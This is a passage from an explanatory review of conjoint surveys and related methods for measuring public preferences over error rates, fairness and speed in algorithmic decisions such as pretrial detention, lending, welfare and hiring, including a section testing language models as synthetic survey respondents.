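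- If the survey is already over, fit a model with every interaction between two attributes and average its effects over realistic profiles. The margins of error are usually much wider.

These remedies have a drawback for error rates. Drawing each rate separately at its real frequency would still produce impossible pairs, since the frontier restricts how the rates combine. Drawing complete profiles from the frontier would avoid that, but the crime rate would then determine the false positive rate, and no analysis could separate their weights. The researcher would learn which point on that frontier people prefer, much as if respondents had seen the frontier itself. But the researcher wouldn't learn how much of an increase in one rate people would accept for a given reduction in the other, and so couldn't apply that tradeoff when better software moves the frontier. Profiles scattered around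 the frontier would be a reasonable compromise.

A researcher may also have no realistic distribution to use. The British survey about children at risk varies how many missed cases and how many needless investigations the software prevents. When planning it, Bogiatzis-Gibbons considered correlating the two numbers but kept the draws independent and uniform because nobody knows the real correlation.

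Even the direction of that correlation depends on the decision. If a council is choosing between products, the better ones may reduce both kinds of error. If it is adjusting the threshold of a single product, catching more at-risk children means investigating more safe ones. No profile in the survey has more needless investigations than social workers already make, so an analyst would have to extrapolate to evaluate such a threshold. The survey does include software that removes every error of both kinds. It appears in one profile in 36, so about 29% of respondents should see it at least once among their twelve profiles.

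Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that such combinations are unlikely to strike respondents as unrealistic. That may keep their answers sensible, but it doesn't make the average over those profiles relevant to a council. Uniform draws are still defensible here because the survey's main purpose is to estimate exchange rates with a utility model, and the weights in a correct utility model don't depend on how often each profile appears. The plan also includes AMCEs, which do depend on those frequencies. For these, the analyst could follow de la Cuesta and colleagues' advice for cases without a real distribution and report results under several assumed distributions.

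### Choosing a threshold

The court with four risk groups can use survey weights to decide which groups to detain. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that a court that weighs prevented crime against the harm of detention, with no fairness constraint, should detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a detention is compared with a crime, which can be estimated from the pretrial survey. Support for a decision-maker fell by 1.1 points for each additional point of crime and by 1.4 points for each point added to both groups' false positive rates.

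Bansak and Paulson treat the crime rate as the share of dangerous defendants whom the court releases. There are 20 dangerous defendants, so preventing one crime lowers the rate by 5 points and gains 5.5 points of support. There are 80 harmless defendants, so detaining one of them raises the false positive rate by 1.25 points and loses 1.75 points of support. If p is a defendant's probability of committing a crime, detention gains support when

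5.5 × p > 1.75 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above 24%. The court should detain the 80% and 30% groups.

But the survey's wording was ambiguous, and respondents may have pictured crimes per hundred defendants instead. Preventing one crime would then lower the rate by only 1 point and gain 1.1 points of support, and the threshold would rise to 61%. At that threshold the court should release the 30% group, so the same survey answers would support detaining 10 people instead of 30.

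The court can choose any point on the smooth frontier. The table uses the researchers' definition of the crime rate and assumes equal false positive rates for both groups. It compares the smooth frontier with a straight one between the same ends, on which the crime rate and the false positive rate always add up to 60. The loss of support is 1.1 times the crime rate plus 1.4 times the false positive rate.

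| Crime rate | False positive rate, curved | Loss of support, curved | False positive rate, straight | Loss of support, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 81 | 50% | 81 |
| 20% | 25% | 57 | 40% | 78 |
| 25% | 20% | 55.5 | 35% | 76.5 |
| 40% | 12.5% | 61.5 | 20% | 72 |
| 50% | 10% | 69 | 10% | 69 |

On the curve, the false positive rate is 500 divided by the crime rate c, so the loss is 1.1c + 700/c. This is smallest when c = √(700/1.1) = 25.2, which gives a false positive rate of 19.8%. There, the false positive rate falls at a rate of 0.79 points per added point of crime, which equals the exchange rate in the weights (1.1/1.4).

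On the straight frontier, each extra percentage point of crime reduces the false positive rate by one point. Respondents would accept that trade every time, so the best setting is the extreme one, with a crime rate of 50%. A developer who wrongly assumed a straight frontier and chose this setting would lose 13.5 points of support compared with the best setting on the curve.

The straight frontier also makes the design very sensitive to the survey estimates. If the weight on crime were 1.5 instead of 1.1, the best crime rate on the curve would fall from 25% to 22%. On the straight frontier, it would fall from 50% to 10%, and the false positive rate would rise from 10% to 50%.

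Curvature in people's preferences matters in the same way. Suppose the response to each rate is a quarter less steep than average at 10% and a quarter steeper at 50%. Each curve would then bend away from a straight line by less than 3 percentage points in the middle, and a researcher might reasonably call the curves roughly linear. This bend moves the best crime rate by less than a percentage point on the curved frontier, but from 50% to 40% on the straight one. A developer therefore needs to know the shape of the frontier before deciding whether a straight-line estimate of preferences is good enough.

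*Joint Optimization of AI Fairness and Utility* (Zhang, Bellamy and Varshney, 2020) works through the whole process for a hypothetical bank, using the credit records of 1,000 people. An applicant gets a loan if the predicted chance of repayment is above a threshold, and there is one threshold for applicants under 26 and another for older applicants. A computer searched for the best pair of thresholds under different priorities.

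| Main priority | Threshold, under 26 | Threshold, older | Profit per applicant | Gap in approval rates | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 95.0% | 92.7% | $130 | 6 points | 11 points |
| Profit and equal approval | 95.1% | 94.6% | $110 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Equal approval | 84.4% | 85.9% | $40 | 0 points | 14 points |
| Equal error rates | 50.9% | 47.4% | −$250 | 8 points | 0 points |

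Exactly equal approval appears to require a much larger sacrifice than nearly equal approval, as it would on a curved frontier, but the researchers calculated these results from only 200 applicants. About 38 of them would have been under 26, so approving one more young applicant would change the gap by nearly 3 points. The difference between a gap of 1 point and none could easily be chance. The priorities were also examples that the researchers chose, not the views of real policymakers.

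### Limits that no exchange rate should override

Zhang and colleagues excluded any pair of thresholds for which one age group's approval rate was less than 80% of the other's, a minimum they took from guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. About half of 10,000 random pairs failed this test and were excluded regardless of the weight on profit.

A survey can still show how much a limit would reduce support. If a law capped the false positive rate at 15% on the invented curve, the crime rate would be 33% and the loss of support would rise from 55.5 to 57.7 points. A cap of 25% would not reduce support, because the best point already meets it. Legislators may want these estimates when they set a limit, but a developer can't use them to justify ignoring it.

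The frontier can matter in court even without a survey. Wilms and Heitz note that a discrimination case may depend on whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. If a bank's system lies inside the frontier, the bank could have made the same profit with a smaller gap between groups. This would be true even if a survey showed that the public cares little about the gap.

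Even within the legal limits, it is debatable whether the setting should be based on average preferences. Bansak and Paulson caution that policymakers have to consider fairness for ethical and possibly legal reasons, even if the public gives it little weight on average. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends adding up weighted measures but argues that the weights should come from deliberation. Kinney imagines one adviser who cares only about accuracy and another who cares only about fairness. If both are indifferent between two gambles on how an algorithm will perform, the overall judgement should rate the gambles equally. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that only a weighted sum of the advisers' utilities meets this condition, though each utility can be nonlinear.

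The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve object to this kind of reasoning because two gambles can look equally good to everyone in advance even though only one risks leaving somebody very badly off. Kinney replies that the advisers are imaginary, so nobody is wronged, but accepts that the objection is serious when the utilities represent the well-being of actual people. Averaging survey answers combines the preferences of actual people, most of whom will never be at risk of wrongful detention. Kinney's argument therefore supports using a weighted sum when one person or institution judges an algorithm, but it does not support taking the weights from a public average.

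The best setting on a frontier may also be worse than a policy that isn't on it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention giving released defendants social services to reduce reoffending, or replacing pretrial jail with supervision in the community. Either policy might reduce crime without increasing wrongful detention, or reduce wrongful detention without increasing crime, but a survey that varies only the error rates of judges and algorithms can't measure support for these policies.

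## Whose preferences are measured, and how reliable the answers are

A developer who uses survey weights to choose an error rate has to decide whose weights to use. Dong and colleagues designed their three surveys, which asked about faster but less accurate welfare decisions, partly to compare claimants' preferences with everyone else's.

### Claimants and everyone else

On the 100-point scale of the two rating surveys, claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants in the United States and 5.7 points lower in the United Kingdom. Claimants' average rating was lower for every combination of time saved and extra errors, by anywhere from almost nothing to 12.8 points. Only 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves were claimants, so the average for the whole sample was just 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'.

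When few claimants answer a city's survey, other residents might be able to speak for them. To test this, Dong and colleagues asked about half of each sample to answer as a member of the other group would. In the British survey, they also paid participants 3 pence for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee.

Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points in the United States and, even with the payment, by 4.2 points in the United Kingdom. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' acceptance by 4.8 points in the United States and by only 0.9 points in the United Kingdom, where the error could be chance. Comparing these errors with the true gaps shows how far each group expected the other to differ from itself.

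| | US ratings, no payment | UK ratings, with payment |
|---|---|---|
| True gap between the groups | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Gap non-claimants expected | −0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Gap claimants expected | 1.1 points | 4.8 points |

In the American survey, each group seems to have assumed that the other felt much as it did. Only the British survey gives clear evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. British non-claimants were no better at understanding claimants if they had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to become claimants.

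The conjoint survey suggests that the groups differ in how much they value a shorter wait. Halving the wait raised a system's chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points among non-claimants but by only 11 among claimants. Both groups reacted strongly to errors. The researchers calculated that claimants would accept 0.2 points of extra error for each 1% off the wait, but non-claimants answering on their behalf would have accepted 0.4. A city that relied on the non-claimants' guesses would therefore overestimate by a factor of two how much extra error claimants would accept for the same reduction in the wait.

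### Differences that averages hide

Dong and colleagues knew in advance which groups to compare, but the important division isn't always obvious. In the survey on AI rules, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety over innovation more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference, so a researcher who had compared only the left and the right would have concluded that people largely agreed.

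*How to detect heterogeneity in conjoint experiments*, by Robinson and Duch, gives an example of a pattern that such comparisons can miss. It uses a survey in which 15,536 people in 13 countries chose which of two people should get a COVID-19 vaccine first. Respondents on the right were generally less likely to prioritise people with low incomes, but this pattern was much weaker in Brazil, India and Uganda. To find this with separate comparisons, a researcher would have to split respondents into 26 small groups, the left and the right in each country.

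Robinson and Duch instead train one machine-learning model on all the answers, using both the profiles and the respondents' characteristics. For each profile a person saw, the model predicts the choice twice, with an attribute at one level and then at another, leaving everything else unchanged. The difference between the two predictions is the attribute's estimated effect for that profile. The average over all the profiles a person saw is the estimated effect for that person.

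This uses the data more efficiently than a separate analysis of each person's few answers. But like the neural network that Acharya and colleagues used, the model can't distinguish between people with the same recorded characteristics.

Economists often use a mixed logit, which assumes that people's weights follow a particular distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its mean and spread. It doesn't need data on respondents' personal characteristics, but the assumed shape can mislead. Suppose half of respondents give accuracy a weight of 4 and the other half a weight of 1, so the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. A bell curve with those values puts more people near 2.5 than anywhere else, although nobody has a weight near 2.5. It also implies that about 5% of people prefer less accurate systems.

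### Answers given at random

Some differences between people's answers reflect mistakes rather than preferences. To measure how often people make mistakes, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published conjoint surveys with new respondents and added a final task that repeated the first with the two profiles' positions swapped. People chose the same profile both times in 73% to 81% of cases, depending on the survey, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Across all the researchers' surveys, none of the 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

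Suppose respondents pick the profile they don't prefer in a share τ of their choices. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

If agreement is 75%, τ is (1 − √0.5)/2, or about 0.15. So about 15% of the answers don't match the respondents' preferences.

These mistakes pull every result towards an even split. If a share p of respondents really prefer a profile, the share who choose it is

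p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ = τ + (1 − 2τ)p

When a researcher subtracts one share from another to calculate an effect, the first τ cancels, leaving the true effect multiplied by 1 − 2τ. With 75% agreement, this factor is 0.71, so a true effect of 20 percentage points appears as 14.

Response error distorts exchange rates less because it shrinks every effect by the same factor. In the hiring survey, an appeal added 15.6 points and a bias audit 6.8. If respondents there had also given the same answer to a repeated task 75% of the time, the true effects would be about 22 and 10 points, but the appeal would still be worth 2.3 times as much as the audit. Response error also leaves break-even points unchanged, because a true share of 50% is still measured as 50%.

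Respondents' mistakes make it easier to conclude that a change is negligible. Wang and colleagues' 90% interval for the change in the appeal's value as errors rose had an upper end of 2.2 points. Dividing by 0.71 raises this to 3.1, which is within their 5-point limit but just above the stricter limit of 3.

The correction assumes that mistakes are equally common for every pair of profiles, but a random utility model implies that people are less consistent when the choice is close. In the invented benefit survey, if all residents had the same weights, they would repeat their answer 80% of the time when one system is favoured 8 to 1 and 56% of the time when it is favoured 2 to 1.

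Clayton and colleagues used 48 pairs of news articles and two separate samples to test whether respondents changed their answers more often on some pairs than on others. Pairs with low agreement in one sample did not reliably have low agreement in the other. However, the smaller sample had only about 50 respondents per pair, so each agreement rate had a margin of error of about 12 points, and the study could have missed moderate differences. Such differences matter because a resident who is torn between two systems isn't making a mistake by choosing differently the second time, and correcting for the change as if it were an error would make a mild preference look firm.

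Comparisons between groups need more care, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Clayton and colleagues often found lower consistency among younger, male and non-white respondents. Suppose a feature has a true effect of 20 points in two groups, but one group gives the same answer to a repeated question 70% of the time and the other 85%. The estimated effects would be about 13 and 17 points, and a researcher might report a difference that doesn't exist.

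Correcting for this in the eight surveys widened about 82% of the gaps between groups, narrowed 12% and reversed 5%. In a survey about immigration, men and women had seemed to differ by 4 points in their reaction to people who had previously entered the country without authorisation. After the correction, the difference was half a point and no longer significant.

Welfare claimants put 51% less weight on speed than non-claimants did, and 9% less on accuracy. Inconsistent answers can't explain why claimants cared less about speed, because they would have shrunk both weights by the same proportion.

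Researchers can easily add a repeated task to a new survey. For a finished survey without one, they can compare each person's answers to different tasks, plot the rate of agreement against the number of attributes that differ, and extend the line back to zero differences. In all eight surveys, this estimate was close to the rate measured with a repeated task, so researchers could try the method on existing surveys about AI.

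### Order, fatigue and attention

In the survey on AI rules, respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg point out that this didn't favour any feature, because each one appeared equally often in both positions. The order would matter if a city always listed its present system first, since that system might get 56% support even from indifferent residents.

The habit may still have reduced the measured effects. If 11.6% of answers came from people who always picked the first proposal, and the others had no such habit, the first proposal would win exactly 55.8% of the time. Those people's answers would contain no information about their preferences, so the 12-point effect of a safety purpose would be about 13.6 points among everyone else.

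Some respondents did not read closely. Only about 61% passed a check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". Effects were slightly larger among those who passed. The pass rate was lowest in India, at 47%, which may help explain the fairly weak preference for safety there. A low pass rate can't explain the weak preference in China, where 69% passed, a higher share than in the United Kingdom or the United States.

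Each respondent considered rules for the workplace, policing and warfare in random order. The effect of a safety purpose did not change significantly from one topic to the next. Compared with the first topic, the preference for government rules was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Since this preference averaged only about 3 points overall, it must have been less than 1 point in the first topic. Fatigue should have weakened both effects as the survey went on. Respondents may instead have needed practice before they noticed a less striking attribute, or the survey may have led them to form a preference they didn't have before.

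Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that surveys exaggerate effects because they show fewer attributes than people consider in real life. In their model, the weights on everything a person considers add up to 1. If the attributes in a survey have a combined weight of 0.6 in real life, leaving out the rest multiplies each remaining weight by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This doesn't change the ratio between any two weights, so it wouldn't distort exchange rates.

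An analysis of 67 experiments about political candidates found that a candidate's gender had a smaller effect in experiments with more attributes. A follow-up experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to see 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 attributes. The effect of gender again tended to fall as attributes were added, although it was unexpectedly large with eight.

Another possible explanation, besides limited attention, is that respondents shown few attributes guess the missing ones. They no longer need to guess a candidate's tax policy, for example, once the survey states it.

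Another part of the model does affect exchange rates. Fu and Li assume that people give extra weight to whatever stands out in a comparison. One measure of how much an attribute stands out is the distance between its value and the average of the two profiles, divided by that average. If two systems wrongly refuse 5 and 15 claimants in 100, the average is 10 and the result is 5/10 = 0.5. If their waits are 7 and 8 weeks, the result is 0.5/7.5 = 0.07, so refusals stand out. If the waits are 2 and 8 weeks, the result is 3/5 = 0.6, and the wait stands out instead. The number of refusals a resident would accept for a shorter wait would then vary from pair to pair. Fu and Li prove that, because of such shifts, an effect can even have opposite signs in a survey and in real life.

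Respondents may also pay more attention to an attribute simply because it varies. In the hiring survey, some systems offered an appeal and others didn't, and adding one made a system much more popular. In their British survey, Dong and colleagues told a random group of respondents that claimants could appeal to a public servant in all twenty cases. Respondents believed it, but it made no significant difference to their willingness to let the AI decide. The two surveys differ in other ways, but a researcher could test this explanation with one survey that presents the same appeal both as a varying attribute and as a fixed one.

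### Asking again on another day

Repeating a task within minutes can detect slips, but not changes of mood or opinion. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a longer test, in which people decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. The concern is that researchers usually ask such questions once and treat the answers as a person's values, so an AI system trained on those answers could learn a passing mood.

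Clayton and colleagues also repeated a survey about political candidates after about a week. Respondents made the same conjoint choice 79.5% of the time, which is within the range for tasks repeated a few minutes apart. So for this subject, most of the inconsistency seems to come from mistakes and from choices between options people like about equally, rather than from changes of mind. Answers to direct questions about the same policies and parties were more consistent, with agreement between 87% and 97%. But many people have held views on parties for years, and may change their minds more easily about a benefits algorithm they have just heard of.

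### Comparing survey choices with real ones

People can answer consistently and still act differently in real life. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives several reasons to expect this. Invented situations leave out much of what matters in real ones, and intentions predict behaviour less well when people face a high personal risk or have little control. Fu and Li cite a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey but not when they received the same information about their own mayor.

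The best evidence in favour of conjoint surveys comes from Switzerland. Between 1970 and 2003, some local councils sent voters a leaflet about each applicant for citizenship and let them decide by secret ballot, according to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Catalyst or Crown Infographic* (2017). In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared these votes with choices in several kinds of survey. A conjoint survey with paired profiles came closest, with estimated effects that were on average within 2 percentage points of those in the real votes. This was a demanding test because pollsters have long suspected that people hide ethnic and religious prejudice, as MIT News notes.

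The result may seem to conflict with the evidence that surveys exaggerate effects. Fu and Li attribute the result to the leaflets, which gave voters almost the same information as the survey. A survey about AI could do the same by showing people only what they will know when they make the real choice. If a city's website will tell claimants the waiting time but not the error rate, a survey that shows both will probably overestimate how much errors affect their choice.

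The Swiss estimates came close to the actual votes without any correction for inconsistent answers. Correcting a 20-point effect by dividing it by 0.71 would have raised it to 28 points. Real voters may also misread leaflets and make hasty choices, so an uncorrected estimate may predict behaviour better, even if a corrected one is a better measure of preferences.

Swiss voters were deciding about other people, so the comparison is most relevant to residents voting on a city's system and less relevant to claimants, who have more at stake. The surveys of job seekers, patients and welfare claimants have no similar record to check against, mostly because these people rarely get to choose which system evaluates them. An employer that offers applicants a human evaluation could start to build such a record by counting how many ask for one, then compare the count with a survey of the same applicants.

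### Language models as respondents

Since surveys are expensive, some researchers have used language models to answer in place of people. Hung, Midha and colleagues tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (September 2026), which covered six published studies with 13 experimental set-ups. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each synthetic respondent a real participant's demographic details and the same profiles that participant saw.

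| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appeared in the chosen profiles | Close to the human figures for every model and set-up |
| Direction of the effects | Right for at least 70% of levels in most cases, or close to it |
| Size of the effects | Typical error often above 5 percentage points |
| Effects within subgroups | Less accurate than the overall effects |
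| Individual choices | No model reached the required score of 0.7 |
| Results from different models | Often further apart than sampling error would explain |

An error of 5 points is large because it equals the median effect in a set of highly cited conjoint experiments. The good result in the first row means little, because random answers would also pass. Suppose 60% of the profiles people choose have a caseworker and 40% don't. A respondent who flipped coins would produce an even split, which is only 0.07 from the 60/40 split on the researchers' measure of distance, far below their limit of 0.3.

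The failure to match individual choices is more informative, though people's inconsistency limits how well any model could do. If people repeat their own answers 73% to 81% of the time, a perfect model of their preferences would still match only about 84% to 89% of their choices. That is well above 0.7, so inconsistency can't fully explain the failure.

All six studies were already published, so their results may also have been in the models' training data. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the agreement they found as an upper limit for these models and suggest running synthetic respondents alongside new surveys, before the results become public. However, they left out reasoning models because of the cost and time involved, and much more capable models already existed, so their results don't show how well those would do.

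Hung and colleagues still think synthetic respondents are useful for testing a survey before paying people to take it. A city might use them to check whether a design gives plausible results overall. They would be a poor substitute for claimants, because the models did worse on subgroups than on the public as a whole, and the welfare surveys show that claimants' views differ from the average.

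## Other ways to ask, compared with conjoint surveys

A conjoint survey is an indirect way to learn how many wrongful refusals residents would tolerate. The city could instead ask them directly, or let them choose among the systems it could buy. These methods produce different kinds of answer. A ranking gives an order, such as refusals ahead of waiting times, while best–worst scaling gives each item a weight. A threshold question gives the number at which a resident's choice changes. A display of attainable systems lets each resident choose a point on a curve, and interviews and juries provide residents' reasons. An engineer setting an error rate needs an amount, which an order or a list of reasons can't provide. But reasons can explain an amount that looks wrong.

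### Direct questions and rankings

Bansak and Paulson, whose respondents chose between decision-makers with different error rates, also asked them directly to name their top priority.

| Top priority | Pretrial release | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Low crime or default rate | 54% | 58% |
| Fairness | 26% | 24% |
| Low false positive rate | 20% | 18% |

Fairness came ahead of low false positives here, but it had the least influence on the choices. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may name it because they feel they should.

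Bansak and Paulson found little sign that people who named fairness as their top priority reacted more to the gap than other respondents did. Only the weight on the crime or default rate varied noticeably with the priority people had named. This counts against the explanation that both results are right because a committed minority cared a great deal about fairness and everyone else ignored it. That explanation was possible because a top-priority question counts people without measuring how strongly they feel. The direct answers are therefore a poor guide to how the same people choose, but they may still be a reasonable guide to what people want officials to consider, especially since the profiles never displayed the gap.

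A survey about fairness audits compared ranking with conjoint choices more fully. The European Union's AI Act lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to check high-risk systems for bias, provided they protect it. One way to protect it is multi-party computation, which splits each record into two scrambled parts and stores them with separate organisations. The organisations can calculate each group's hiring rate together, but neither can read anyone's record.

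*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) asked job seekers in Europe what kind of audit they would share their data with. The 795 people in the analysis each completed five conjoint tasks. In each task, they could choose one of two audit designs, described by seven attributes, or reject both. They then ranked the seven attributes by importance. The table shows four of the attributes. With seven attributes, one of average importance would score 14.3% by either method.

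| Attribute | Levels in the conjoint tasks | Importance in choices | Importance in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None, $1 or $5 | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| Goal of the audit | Best candidates, equal treatment of groups, or equal treatment of similar people | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Protection of the data | Encryption, or encryption with split storage | 15.1% | 19.1% |
| Data collected | Three sets, from demographics alone to a full hiring record | 10.8% | 17.6% |

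Of the seven attributes, payment came first in the choices but last in this part of the ranking. He and colleagues suggest that people choose between concrete designs by intuition but rank abstract attributes more deliberately. A simpler explanation is that even the weakest level of protection in the conjoint tasks was encryption, so respondents could ignore that attribute without much risk. A person ranking "how is data protected?" may imagine no protection at all.

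Participants also rated every level separately, and their ratings support this explanation. On a scale converted to 0–100%, no payment scored 40% and a $5 gift card 80%, while the two kinds of protection scored 76% and 86%. If we calculate importance from these gaps, as conjoint researchers do from utilities, payment accounts for about 38% of the total and protection for about 10%. Participants didn't have to give up anything to rate a level, so trade-offs can't be the main reason payment came first.

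The methods agreed better on which people care about which attributes. For each attribute, the researchers tested which personal traits predicted the importance a respondent gave it, once with the choices and once with the ranking. For 70% to 85% of the traits, the two results did not conflict. For example, people who actively protected their privacy gave payment less weight by both measures, though the effect in the choices was not significant. This agreement is modest, since two unrelated measures would point in the same direction half the time, and a trait with no effect on one measure presumably did not count as a conflict.

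He and his colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of answer. A designer deciding how much to pay needs the choices or the ratings, because a ranking contains no amounts. The ranking would be more useful for writing the consent form, because it lists what people worry about before they think about particular options.

### Best–worst scaling

In best–worst scaling, respondents see a short list and pick the most and least important items. Suppose the city's list is "few wrongful refusals", "short waits", "an appeal" and "an explanation". A resident who picks "few wrongful refusals" as most important and "an explanation" as least important has settled five of the six possible pairs, leaving only "short waits" and "an appeal" uncompared. After several such lists, the researcher can score each item as the number of times people picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked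 it as least important.

Unlike on a rating scale, respondents can't call everything very important. *Stated Preference Research in Otolaryngology*, a review of surveys about ear, nose and throat care, adds that the method avoids problems such as people favouring one part of a scale. But an item such as "few wrongful refusals" doesn't specify a number, so its score has the same weakness as a rank.

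In another version, respondents see one complete system, such as one with 15 wrongful refusals per hundred, a two-week wait and an appeal, and pick its best and worst features. If the numbers vary from system to system, the researcher can place 5, 10 and 15 refusals on the same scale as one-week and two-week waits, which gives several points on a curve. People also find this task manageable. When researchers gave older people both this task and a choice experiment, the vast majority gave usable answers to this task, but only about half did so for the choice experiment.

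The method is less demanding for respondents partly because they don't have to accept a bad feature to get a good one. A resident can call 15 refusals the worst feature of a system without deciding whether a shorter wait would make up for it. Whitty, Walker and colleagues (2014), in *A Think Aloud Study Comparing the Validity and Acceptability of Discrete Choice*, had 24 adults think aloud while doing both kinds of task. In the choice experiment, the participants clearly weighed several attributes against one another, which is what a researcher who needs an exchange rate should want to see.

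### The highest error rate people say they accept

The most direct question about a continuous factor is how much of it people would accept. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner put this question to a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (2021). For credit scoring, interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and estimate how many the credit agency mistakenly rates as solvent. They then asked for the highest number of such mistakes respondents would accept. Other questions covered the opposite error, and predictions about reoffending, job applicants and healthy behaviour.

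Respondents accepted error rates of 5% to 7% on average and expected about 20% to 30%. The table compares these answers with the actual performance of two systems. The researchers measured accuracy as an area under a curve. Under their simplifying assumptions, this area equals one minus the average of the two error rates, so the last two columns show it converted back into errors.

| | Errors accepted | Errors expected | Actual errors |
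|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | about 5% to 6% | about 20% | about 19% |
| Predicting reoffending | about 5% to 7% | about 25% | about 32% |

If officials treated these answers as legal limits, neither system would be allowed to operate. Respondents could ask for few errors of both kinds at once, although a given system can usually reduce one kind only by making more of the other. They also didn't have to accept a longer wait or a higher cost in exchange for accuracy. People accept more errors when a system has other advantages. In the hiring survey by Wang and colleagues, job seekers still chose a system 36% of the time when it wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants.

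The order of the questions may also have mattered. Respondents always estimated the errors before giving their limit, and those who expected more errors also accepted more, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43. Some may have reasoned that mistakes are more acceptable when a task is hard. Others may have just lowered the number they had already given. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking a random half of respondents for the limit first.

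The average of people's stated limits can be a rate that most of them would reject. Suppose five residents would accept at most 0, 2, 5, 8 and 15 wrongful refusals per hundred. The average limit is 6, but only two of the five would accept a system with that rate. The city learns more by counting how many residents have limits at or above each rate, which shows how support falls as wrongful refusals rise: 80% at 2 per hundred, 60% at 5, 40% at 8 and 20% at 15.

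The German answers also show how an average can mislead when an analyst converts respondents' limits into another measure. Among 1,000 people, about 21 default on a loan within a year. On average, respondents required the agency to catch 20 of them and would let it wrongly flag 58 of the other 979. Only 20 of the 78 flagged people, or 26%, would then default. But Rebitschek and colleagues calculated this share for each respondent first and got an average of 63%. Suppose two people both require the agency to catch 20 defaulters, but one accepts no false alarms and the other accepts 116. The first requires a share of 100% and the second about 15%, which average 57%, although the two accept an average of 58 false alarms. If a regulator quoted 63% as the reliability the public demands, the figure would match the limits of hardly any respondents.

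### Threshold and matching questions

A threshold question measures how much of one thing a person would give up to get another. In *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for rare inherited disorders, patients chose between their usual treatment and a more beneficial one that carried risks. The researchers varied a risk until the patient switched, to find the highest risk that patient would accept for the benefit.

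*Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis*, a plan for a review of patient surveys, describes two older versions of the idea. In a time trade-off, people choose between living with an illness and living fewer years in full health. In a standard gamble, they choose between living with the illness and taking a treatment that could cure them or kill them immediately. In both, the researcher changes the years or the chance of death until the person finds the two options equally good.

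The quickest way to find a break-even point is bisection, in which each question splits the remaining range in half. Suppose a city's caseworkers take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI would take one week but wrongly refuse more eligible claimants. One resident would accept up to 11 extra refusals per hundred for the faster decision, but not 12. The researcher assumes only that she would accept 0 and reject 32.

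| Extra refusals offered | Her answer | Range left | Final range if only this answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 0 to 16 | 16 to 17 |
| 8 | Yes | 8 to 16 | 7 to 8 |
| 12 | No | 8 to 12 | 12 to 13 |
| 10 | Yes | 10 to 12 | 9 to 10 |
| 11 | Yes | 11 to 12 | 10 to 11 |

Five answers narrow the range from 32 to 1, each halving it. A conjoint survey would need far more answers to measure one person's exchange rate this precisely.

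The last column shows the drawback of that speed. If she says yes to 16 by mistake, the researcher asks only about higher numbers. She then correctly rejects 24, 20, 18 and 17, and her recorded break-even point is between 16 and 17, five too high. A mistake on the last question moves the result by only one. The mistakes that distort the result most should be the rarest, because they occur on offers far from her limit, where the choice is easy.

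If mistakes were equally common on every question, they would distort the results more. Clayton and colleagues' repeated conjoint tasks suggest that about 15% of answers don't match people's preferences. At that rate, only 44% of residents would answer all five questions without a mistake (0.85⁵). Suppose everyone would accept 3 extra refusals but not 4, so the true break-even point is about 3.5. The average recorded point would be about 6.4, because mistakes can raise a low limit much further than they can lower it. The median would still be 3.5, so researchers should report it rather than the average.

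Researchers can also catch most mistakes by asking again about the two ends of the final range. A single wrong answer always leaves the number it concerned at one of those ends, as with 16 in the first row, so a resident who made one mistake has a chance to correct it.

Residents may take the first number in the sequence as a hint about what is reasonable. Researchers can test for this by varying that number at random, though starting away from the middle usually takes more questions. A matching question avoids the hint by asking residents to supply the number themselves. The researcher tells them that the caseworkers take eight weeks and the AI takes one, then asks how many extra refusals would make the two equally good. One answer gives an exact break-even point, but the question is hard. Residents who have never thought about it may write down a round number, and the researcher couldn't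 tell from the answer that they were guessing.

Both methods change one factor and hold everything else fixed, so the result applies only to the systems described. If the city also wanted to know whether the limit depends on the presence of an appeal, an explanation or an audit, it would have eight combinations to test. At five questions each, every resident would have to answer 40 questions. A conjoint survey is better for studying several features at once because it spreads the combinations over many people, but a threshold question works well when only one number is left to decide.

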